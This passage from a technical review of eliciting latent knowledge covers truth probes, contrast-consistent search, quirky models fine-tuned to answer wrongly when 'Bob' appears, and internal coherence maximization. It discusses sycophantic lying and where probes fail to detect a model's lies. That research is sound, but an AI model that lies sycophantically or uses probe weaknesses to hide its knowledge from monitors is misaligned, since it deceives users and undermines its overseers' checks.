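In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to these samples, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one in 9% of all questions. The model apparently represented these answers as correct but would almost never have produced them. This limits the gain from sampling many answers and picking the best. Using the probe to pick raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

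Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that when a model fails to produce an answer it recognises, it often goes wrong at the first token. They gave 16 chat models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. Among answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Some of these corrections could be guesses, since a model told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct start with an incorrect one that was about equally likely and led to the same type of answer. Four models continued the correct start more confidently on 60 to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. But in the model they examined most closely, the correct start usually ranked below the model's own wrong one,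 so the model rarely produced it without help.

That confidence comes from output probabilities, which suggests that some of this knowledge is visible without a probe. Similarly, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that knowledge which seems accessible only through a model's internals may come out under the right prompt. Given the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95 to 98% of the facts tested, but without written reasoning they failed to answer reliably on roughly a quarter to a third of them. Most models also did worse on questions that reversed the order in which the source gave the fact, but not when they could pick the answer from a list.

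### Why the choice of output score matters

The apparent advantage of activations over outputs depends on how the outputs are scored. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty labelled questions to find a direction in a model's activations. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the right one, then averaged these differences across questions. They scored a new answer by how far its activations lay along that direction. Across five models, this method picked the right option more often than the output probabilities did, by up to 32 percentage points on science and general-knowledge questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA.

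The output score in that comparison was the probability the model gave each option's text as a continuation of the question, a method called cloze scoring. A correct answer in unusual words may get a low probability because of its wording. The alternative is to list the options in the prompt with letters and compare the probabilities of the letters, so that the model has all the options in its context when it answers. Beating cloze scoring doesn't show that the direction would also beat this method.

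Gekhman and colleagues also found that a probe on the model's activations predicts the right answer better than the model's probability of producing it. But their "True" score, for which the model judges an answer rather than producing it, beat their other output scores in every setting. Without that score, the probe's small lead for Llama would have been considerably larger.

Even the "True" score may understate what the outputs contain, because it was computed for one answer at a time. "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both scored 0.980, and a prompt that showed both might have separated them. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as hidden only if the activations beat every possible output score, but they could test only three. However, a list of options might help because it gives the model something to reason from, and the score would then measure more than what the model would recognise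 when shown one answer alone.

The leads in the two studies are also not directly comparable, because the studies measure success differently. If the correct answer ranks second among five, it beats three of the four wrong ones and K is 0.75, but a multiple-choice test counts the question as wrong. A probe can therefore improve K a lot without picking more right answers. Relative gaps also look larger than absolute ones. The rise from 0.887 to 0.964 in the logic experiment is 7.7 points, or 8.7% in relative terms. Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probe on about 2,000 questions, compared with the fifty used to find the direction.

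The direction's lead over the model's outputs was largest on TruthfulQA. One would most expect outputs to fall short there, because a model that predicts text may find popular mistakes likely. But the direction was learned from labelled TruthfulQA questions, so it may have picked up on how that benchmark words its true answers. Other results in the same work give some reason to suspect this. In two small models, the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to one another, and a direction learned from science questions didn't carry over to TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that models represent different kinds of correctness separately, but directions that had each learned the habits of one benchmark would give much the same results.

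### What the text alone gives away

Even a probe that beats every output score still has to beat a classifier that sees only the text.

Villuri and colleagues graded the conclusions that models wrote themselves in two ways. They first counted an answer as correct if it contained enough of the right keywords. With these labels, the classifier with ten surface features scored 0.870 and the probe scored 0.856. Two stronger language models later graded the answers more strictly, and the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the surface-feature classifier then scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models' failures were mostly easy to spot, because they wrote fragments and half-finished conclusions. The probe had looked informative with the keyword labels because those labels depended on the same surface features.

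A question's wording is sometimes a poor predictor of whether a model will answer it correctly. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) tests whether probes can predict a Gemma 3 model's errors before it answers. On one collection of general questions, a classifier that saw only the question's words scored 0.547, hardly better than chance, and the best probe scored 0.26 higher. But on two medical question sets, the same kind of classifier beat a probe that used all the activations, by 0.687 to 0.577 and by 0.583 to 0.444.

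Output probabilities can do better if they are fitted to labels, as probes are. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested how well each method predicts which physics problems will lead a model to take a shortcut. A classifier fitted to the model's output uncertainty scored 0.727. The probe scored 0.033 higher, a difference well within the noise for 135 groups of problems.

A further test is to train the probe on one set of questions and use it on another without refitting, since surface habits often differ between sets. Kazei did this with three small chat models. The correctness probe for Llama, which had a large lead over text-only classifiers, kept about 81% of that lead on new question sets, but the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs. Model size doesn't seem to be the reason, because the probe for a Qwen model with more parameters than the Llama one led by only about 6 points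 on obscure facts, compared with 25 for Llama. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) found in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that earlier results on truth probes held up only partly on more realistic statements, and that probes still struggled with true and false answers that models had written themselves. The same difficulty applies to probes that find their direction without labels.

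## Searching the activations for a truth direction

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, and the truth probes described so far learned that direction from labelled answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find such a direction without labels. CCS relies on the coherence condition that a claim and its negation should get opposite readings. They expected few features other than truth to meet this condition.

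### How the search works

1. Write each question out twice, once with each answer. For the pencil problem, one text asks whether the solution is correct and ends with "Yes". The other is identical but ends with "No". These two texts are a contrast pair. One of them is true, but the method gets no information about which.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token.
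3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract this mean from each of them. Do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, a probe could just read the last word, score every "Yes" text as 1 and every "No" text as 0, and look perfectly consistent.
4. Fit a linear probe to these activations. For each pair it gives p⁺ (the score of the "Yes" text) and p⁻ (the score of the "No" text). Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the loss below as small as possible on average.
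5. Score each question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Questions that score above 0.5 form one group and the rest form another.
6. Decide which group means "yes".

The loss for a pair is

L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The confidence term is small when at least one score is close to 0, which discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Here is the loss for three possible pairs of scores:

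| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose the solution is correct, so "Yes" is the true answer. Then the scores p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 are roughly right, while p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.9 are confidently wrong, yet the wrong scores have the lower loss. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ never changes the loss, so the loss can't distinguish true from false.

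The last step is to decide which group is true and which is false. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored both ways of naming the groups against the golden labels and kept the better one. Canavan and colleagues also chose the sign with the higher AUROC in their 2026 stress tests. This choice uses only one bit of information from the labels, but it can make a bad probe look better than it is, because even a random direction can never score below chance. Burns and colleagues describe a way to avoid labels in principle. If claims A and B land in opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The group that contains "A and B" is therefore the false one, provided the probe can handle compound claims.

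### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, which covered reviews, topics, entailment, story endings, and questions about facts and common sense. The six models are long out of date, and most weren't base models. UnifiedQA, for example, had already been trained in question answering. The averages exclude one model, T0, whose training data included nine of the ten datasets. The zero-shot baseline used a threshold that made half the answers positive.

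| Accuracy (%) | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS beat zero-shot prompting by an average of 4 points across all five models, but by less than 2 points when T5 is excluded. Its accuracy varied less from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for zero-shot prompting. The probe trained with labels was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

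The datasets also had equal numbers of each answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail without this balance, and argues that it may therefore not be truly unsupervised. Subtracting the means is one likely cause of these failures. If 90% of the "Yes" texts are true, their mean contains most of what true texts have in common, and subtracting it leaves 36% of the variance that truth would contribute in a balanced set.

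Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS would still work when a model's outputs were wrong. They put a series of absurd answers before the real question, including one that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most models. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But a series of correct answers had a similar effect on the outputs, so the unusual prompt, rather than the falsehoods, may have caused the drop.

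Another test in the same paper gives better evidence that CCS can find information that the outputs don't show. The test used a version of DeBERTa without the extra fine-tuning and put the label in the middle of the text, so that the output at the final token was less likely to reveal the answer. On product reviews, CCS was 93.7% accurate and the outputs were 71.6% accurate. But the concept was sentiment, which is probably easier to find than truth.

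### What the contrast pairs contribute

A much simpler method did nearly as well, averaging 70.1% accuracy compared with 71.2% for CCS. It takes the difference between the two halves of each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component), with no explicit consistency rule. In 2023 Scott Emmons argued from these results that the contrast pairs account for most of the accuracy and that the new loss adds little. The two halves of a pair have nearly everything in common, so once the effect of the last word is removed, the main remaining difference may well be that one is true and the other false. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues largely agreed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), after finding in their own experiments that the two methods gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

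The similarity has a mathematical explanation, which Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, set out. If X and Y are the positions of a pair's two halves along some direction, with the means already subtracted, then

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The squared terms are large when the halves lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. Maximizing variance therefore rewards much the same things as the CCS loss.

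Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the loss separately on Llama 2 7B. On five datasets where CCS worked well, the confidence term alone gave accuracies of 81 to 100%, while the consistency term alone gave 60 to 70%. Consistency is easy to achieve along a direction where the activations barely vary, because every text then scores about 0.5 and every pair adds up to about 1. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with more variance, where consistency is more informative.

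Their results only partly support Emmons, however. When they took the activations from the full stop after the answer instead of the answer itself, the principal-component method fell to 51% on statements about cities, while CCS still reached 98%. Schouten and Bloem therefore propose still measuring consistency, but relative to how much the activations vary. Their version has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on the probe's random starting weights.

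It performs about as well as CCS, whose accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. On Llama 2, CCS was right about 99% of the time on statements about cities and on Spanish–English translations, but only 54% on RTE, an entailment dataset. Schouten and Bloem suggest that CCS is unreliable when the pairs in a dataset don't isolate a single contrasting feature.

### Why any yes-or-no feature can fit

A more basic objection applies even where CCS is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues proved that its loss isn't specific to truth. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. Now define a probe by

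p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The consistency term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. Since h is either 0 or 1, the smaller of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence term is 0 too. The loss is therefore zero, its minimum, and the probe's answer to every question is h. This holds for all 2^1000 ways of labelling 1,000 questions.

The method has the same flaw with real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. A trained probe's verdicts can be reversed on any set of questions by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻, so that a pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The sum still differs from 1 by the same amount. The original confidence term changes only because it rewards scores near 0 and not scores near 1. Once this imbalance is corrected, as Farquhar and colleagues did, the old and new probes have exactly the same loss.

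The proof establishes which probes the loss allows, but not which ones training will find. A linear probe can't express every possible feature, and training may be more likely to find some of those it can express. CCS could therefore still find truth in practice if truth is the most prominent feature that the loss allows. Its success would then depend on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and the logic of negation would not guarantee it.

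### Planted words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested the methods on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both prompts in a contrast pair. The principal-component method then sorted the reviews by the added word, and its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Of 50 CCS probes trained from different random starting weights, many identified the added word with 100% accuracy, but others didn't. A probe trained with labels still classified sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information.

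This is puzzling, because a probe that detects "Banana" should give both halves of a pair the same score, which violates consistency. Laurito and colleagues explain it by supposing that models represent combinations of features along separate directions. Suppose that one direction has these values:

| | "Banana" | "Shed" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "positive" | +1 | −1 |
| Answer "negative" | −1 | +1 |

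Each row averages zero, so subtracting the mean for each answer changes nothing. Every pair has one member at +1 and the other at −1, so a probe along this direction can be both confident and consistent even though its output depends only on the added word.

Real datasets are unlikely to contain such words, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried inserting an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen view of the review. Most of the probes found without labels predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model was more resistant, so they had to repeat her opinion several times to get a clear effect. As they point out, this doesn't prove that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The probes may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer,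 a combination like the one in the table.

In another experiment, the prompt used worked examples to show how Alice answers, but didn't give her answer to the final question. She sorts texts by topic correctly, except that she refuses to call anything a company because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, although they did well on other texts. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to the human simulator in the diamond problem, but its result is the least certain, because the principal-component method stayed accurate and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the CCS result on three other models.

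Farquhar and colleagues also found that accuracy on TruthfulQA improved when the prompt included instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths. They argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. This argument seems weaker, because instructions may change what the model computes as well as what the probe finds. Burns and colleagues had acknowledged that CCS can work only if the model evaluates the claim while reading it.

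### Removing the distraction

A possible remedy is to subtract the mean within a group of prompts. In the "Banana" table, every "positive" text among the "Banana" prompts has the value +1, so subtracting the mean of that group leaves zero. The sentiment remains because the group contains both good and bad reviews.

Laurito and colleagues do this without having to know what the distraction is. They average the activations of the two halves of each pair, which should cancel anything that differs between the halves, including truth. A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by what remains, such as the added word. They subtract the means and rescale the activations separately within each cluster, and fit the probe as before. They call this cluster normalization. On Mistral 7B, it had these effects on accuracy:

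| | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted words, CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Planted words, principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion, CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion, principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Without cluster normalization, the planted words were as harmful as before, but Alice's opinion had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Cluster normalization made almost no difference to prompt sensitivity. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, the principal-component method scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with the instruction to avoid myths, regardless of normalization.

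The remedy works for distracting features that are the same in both halves of a pair and divide the data into clusters. It doesn't remove a feature such as "most people would accept this answer", which reverses between the two halves, as truth does. Averaging the halves cancels that feature out, so the clustering algorithm can't detect it and normalization leaves it in place. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge that it simulates.

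Adding more consistency rules may not help either, because a representation of some coherent person's beliefs would obey them too. Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to have many truth-like features, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps it predict internet text. They disagree with Collin Burns's earlier suggestion that there are only a few, which researchers could list and check. Nobody has counted these features, though their number affects how much outside information is needed to pick out the right one.

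### Models that give Bob wrong answers

Researchers can also test probes on models trained to make errors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". On addition problems, for example, they learn to accept a sum with "Bob" in the prompt only if the sum's first digit is one too high.

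In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. They measured

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, 0.53 on average, is the AUROC of a probe that has learned to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, comes from a probe that has learned the correct answers from Alice's prompts. The results were:

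| Probe | Use of labels | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on contrast pairs | throughout | 75% | not tested |
| CCS | to settle the sign | 54% | 15% |
| Principal component | to settle the sign | 54% | 36% |

The best probe trained with labels reached an AUROC of about 0.79 on questions that were harder than its training examples and that the model answered wrongly. When only the name changed, it recovered 89% of the gap. This suggests that the models kept a representation of the correct answer even when they gave Bob a different one.

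The results are less encouraging for unsupervised probes. Adding Bob's hard questions to the fitting data, which is possible because CCS needs no labels, cut the share that CCS recovered from 54% to 15% (an AUROC of about 0.58). The presence of Bob's name may have acted like "Banana" and given the probe another feature to find. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and the principal-component method don't benefit directly from being unsupervised.

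The wording of the questions also had a large effect. On Mistral 7B, with all questions included, the principal-component method recovered 35% of the gap when every question followed one template. It recovered nothing with a mixture of templates, but 67% when the same varied questions all ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct.

One advantage of the two methods is that they rarely switched to following the model's wrong answers. When they failed, they had usually done poorly on Alice's questions as well, so a researcher could have anticipated the failure. Probes trained with labels were less predictable, because in later layers some that did well for Alice then predicted Bob's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer.

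However, these models are a fairly easy test. Their fine-tuning included correct answers for Alice on the same kinds of question, which may have made the truth easier to find than in a model trained only to give wrong answers.

### How general truth directions are

Much of the recent research fits truth directions with labels, so researchers can test whether a general direction exists without also having to find it unsupervised. *Social Priors* (2026), for example, fitted a direction to labelled statements about cities and translations, along with their negations. The direction separated other true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 in each of 15 models. But a direction with a high AUROC can still be a weak detector. At a 1% false positive rate, this one typically caught only half of the positive cases.

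Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far such directions generalize. They used labeled statements to train probes on Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chat model. The statements covered five kinds of truth: definitional, factual, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on, generalized well to the other four, and also worked on some existing tests of deception.

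But these probes largely failed on two new kinds of lying, with an AUROC of around 0.55. For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch from the model's original answer to the user's as a lie. Some switches might have been sincere, since a claim of expertise is a reason to reconsider. Still, a probe trained on these examples could tell the two cases apart, so the model represented the difference somewhere.

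For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counted as the lie because it broke the user's expectation. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would be near 1. The probes scored 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably. It's debatable which of the two a truth probe should track, and researchers have to decide before choosing the labels.

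When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that a model can contain general truth directions alongside narrower ones, and that a probe trained on a single domain may find a mixture of the two. But they found the general direction using labelled examples from every domain, including both new kinds of lying. There is no obvious reason why a search without labels, run on ordinary facts, would find the general direction rather than a narrow one that fits those facts equally well.

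The search may work better in base models. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. These scores don't measure whether the models use the general direction. In the 8-billion-parameter chat model, steering the activations along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while most of the narrower directions slightly strengthened it.

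The choice of layer also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on labeled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of a chat model with 8 billion parameters, the probes were almost perfect on the plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones. They almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, as one would expect if they only detected whether a city and a country belong together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

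This helps explain the earlier failures on negation that Herrmann and Levinstein reported, and it suggests that some of them depended on the choice of layer. Model ability may matter too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the direction for plain statements and the general truth direction become more similar as models become more capable.

Moving to a later layer didn't solve everything. Poulis and colleagues also asked how many cities in a list were in a given country. Probes did well with two cities, where the model could compare two separate facts, but with five it had to count. A probe trained on the two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was there but along a different direction. With arithmetic, the limit seemed to lie in the activations themselves. Probes trained on sums with one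 operation worked well on similar sums, but probes did poorly on sums with three operations even when trained on them.

The pencil problem takes several steps, so it may be closer to these harder cases than to statements about Paris. But a model that reads a worked solution doesn't have to do all the arithmetic itself, and Poulis and colleagues didn't test that situation.

They did find that asking the model for a judgement can help. When they put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without it. A probe trained on sums with two operations had carried over only weakly to factual statements, but it scored 0.96 on them when the question was included.

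## Searching for labels that predict one another

CCS looks for a concept in a model's activations. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses output probabilities instead. It searches for a set of labels that a base model can predict from one another. It then uses those labels like human-supplied ones, either to fine-tune the model or as worked examples in a long prompt.

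Suppose a prompt contains fifty solutions to school maths problems, each labelled "true" or "false" except the last. If the 49 labels track correctness, a model that can recognise correctness should predict the missing label confidently. If the labels are random, there is no pattern to continue. Labels that follow a concept the model knows should therefore predict one another better than labels that follow no concept.

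### The score

ICM scores a set of labels in two parts. The first is mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples in D)

Here D is the set of labelled examples, xᵢ is one example and yᵢ is its label. Each term in the sum is the log-probability that the model assigns to yᵢ when prompted with xᵢ and all the other labelled examples. The sum is zero if the model assigns probability 1 to every label, and negative otherwise.

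A set in which every label is "true" can also do well on this measure, because a model that has just read "true" fifty times tends to predict it again. The second part of the score therefore counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

where c(i, j) is 1 if labels i and j contradict each other and 0 if they don't. The sum covers each pair in both orders, so a single contradictory pair adds 2.

People write simple rules for what counts as a contradiction. Two solutions to the pencil problem can't both be correct if one gives the answer 4 and the other gives 5. In Alpaca, each comparison appears in both directions, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true.

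The overall score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

### Four statements about harmlessness

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about harmlessness, for which the best labels are false, true, false, true. The requests and probabilities in the version below are invented.

One user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. Response A recommends petrol and a match, and response B recommends calling pest control. Another user asks how to lose weight quickly. Response C recommends two weeks without food, and response D recommends smaller meals. The statements are:

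1. A is more harmless than B.
2. B is more harmless than A.
3. C is more harmless than D.
4. D is more harmless than C.

There are 16 ways to label them, including these four:

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three (invented) | 50 × P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
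| true, false, true, false | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

In the first row, for example, 50 × P is 50 × 4 × log 0.9, or about −21.1.

The third row inverts the labels in the first. Neither row contains a contradiction, so the consistency rule can't choose between them, just as the CCS loss can't distinguish true from false. Mutual predictability favors one row over the other because the labels are English words, and the model has learned from its training text how people use "true" and "false". This advantage would presumably disappear if the labels were "X" and "Y". It could also shrink in a long prompt, since a model given a hundred inverted examples may start to follow the inverted rule.

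The last row, which labels everything true, has the highest score. It contains two contradictory pairs, so I is 4, but that penalty is smaller than the gain from its slightly higher predictability, which is multiplied by α = 50. If α is lowered to 20, the all-true labels still score higher, at −8.1 compared with −8.4 for the correct ones. With these probabilities, the correct labels score highest only when α is below about 18.5. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U alone also left many contradictions in the labels for real data, so they added a step that repairs contradictions directly.

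### How the search works

With 2,560 examples there are 2^2560 possible sets of labels, so nobody can score them all. ICM builds up one set gradually:

1. Choose eight examples at random, give them random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw another example. Unlabelled examples that share a consistency rule with labelled ones, such as a second solution to the same maths problem, are up to 100 times as likely to come up. The search can also draw an example that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
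3. Give the example whichever label the model finds more probable in light of all the other labels in the set.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples involved and choose the one with the highest U.
5. Compare the new U with the old one. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has fallen, keep the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in U and T is a temperature that falls as the search goes on.
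6. Return to step 2.

Starting with eight labels is a compromise. With no starting labels, the model had too little context to infer the task, and its accuracy was close to chance. When every example started with a label, whether random or from zero-shot prompting, the search often got stuck in a poor solution.

ICM repairs contradictions before it compares the new set of labels with the old one, so that a correct label can be accepted despite earlier mistakes. Suppose the set already contains three solutions to the pencil problem that end in 4, all wrongly labelled true, and the search then correctly labels a solution that ends in 5 as true. A search that only counted contradictions would tend to reject the new label. ICM first checks whether changing the older labels would give a better set.

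The published pseudocode keeps a repair only if it raises U, a condition missing from the written description. In the harmlessness example, this condition would stop the search from getting from the all-true labels, which score −14.3, to the correct ones, which score −21.1, because at least one step has to lower the score. The algorithm could rule out a case like this only if it kept repairs whether or not they raised U.

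Step 5 comes from simulated annealing, an optimization method named after the slow cooling of metal. A search that only ever accepts improvements can get stuck at a solution that no single change improves, so annealing accepts some bad changes early on and fewer later. Wen and colleagues use

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n))

where n is the number of the current iteration. The temperature starts at 10 and can't fall below 0.01, but with this formula it never gets close to that floor. It is about 1.8 at the hundredth iteration and 1.3 at the thousandth.

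Adding a label usually lowers U, because a log-probability can't be above zero. If a new label has a probability of 0.9 and leaves the other labels exactly as predictable as before, then Δ is 50 × log 0.9, or −5.3. The search accepts such a label 59% of the time at the first iteration but only 5% of the time at the hundredth. At the hundredth iteration, it still accepts a label with a probability of 0.99 76% of the time. Later in the search, a new label is therefore unlikely to be accepted unless it is nearly certain or makes the existing labels more predictable.

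This also explains why a high α can nearly stop the search. With α = 20, the label whose probability is 0.9 would be accepted 31% of the time at the hundredth iteration. Wen and colleagues sometimes reduced α to 20 or 30 for this reason, based on the speed of the search rather than accuracy on labelled data.

On batches of 128 examples, the search averaged 2.0 iterations per label for Alpaca, 2.5 for TruthfulQA and 3.9 for GSM8K. But each iteration takes a lot of compute because the model has to rescore the labels already in the set. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the compute required was prohibitive and that they had trouble reproducing the published results. The labelled examples also have to fit into the model's context window together, so this form of ICM doesn't work with long texts.

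### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues used the base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. ICM labelled 2,560 training examples for GSM8K, 2,560 for TruthfulQA and 2,048 for Alpaca, and the test sets had 2,971, 1,000 and 933 examples respectively. The fourth task was to pick the blog post that a man had written.

The table compares ICM's labels with golden or human labels, labels from the chat model GPT-4o, and CCS. GPT-4o judged each example ten times, and the majority verdict became the label.

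| Test accuracy (%) | ICM labels | Golden or human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (golden) | 77.0 | not reported |

ICM came within about a point of golden labels on all three tasks that had golden labels for training. It also beat zero-shot prompting of Meta's chat versions of Llama by a wide margin, although Wen and colleagues note that, as far as they know, Meta didn't train those models directly on these tasks. On TruthfulQA, ICM was moderately worse than golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter model and about as good with the larger one. Training on labels with the same error rate as ICM's but randomly placed errors gave worse results, so tolerance of label noise doesn't by itself explain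 ICM's performance.

The Alpaca result needs a different interpretation because its golden labels are a majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. A base model has read many people's opinions, so its labels may resemble an average, which should predict a majority vote better than one person does. The model could therefore beat individual annotators without having better judgement than people. Its lead is also small, at 2.5 points. With 933 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of examples alone.

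The author task is a better test of whether ICM can go beyond its supervisors, because the correct labels come from the bloggers, who stated their own gender. The annotators' accuracy was 60% on the test examples and only 53.8% on the 48 training examples they labelled for use in prompts, so a model had little to learn from their labels. ICM avoided this problem because it doesn't use human labels.

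It is less clear how much ICM improved on zero-shot prompting. Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75% on this task, compared with about 65% in the original experiments. They don't know why the figures differ, but the prompt format may be part of the reason. The prompts in the ICM code ended with a stray space. Llama normally treats the space before a word as part of that word, so in its training text a separate space mostly comes before a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space at the end, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and few-shot accuracy with random labels by more. The original baselines were therefore probably too low, and the space may have lowered ICM's accuracy too.

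### Could the answers have leaked?

Wen and colleagues at first thought their results were too good to be true, because the accuracy was so close to that of a model trained on the real answers. They repeated the experiment several times on different datasets. They also copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran the algorithm on that file. One of them then independently replicated the findings with another codebase and a different base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

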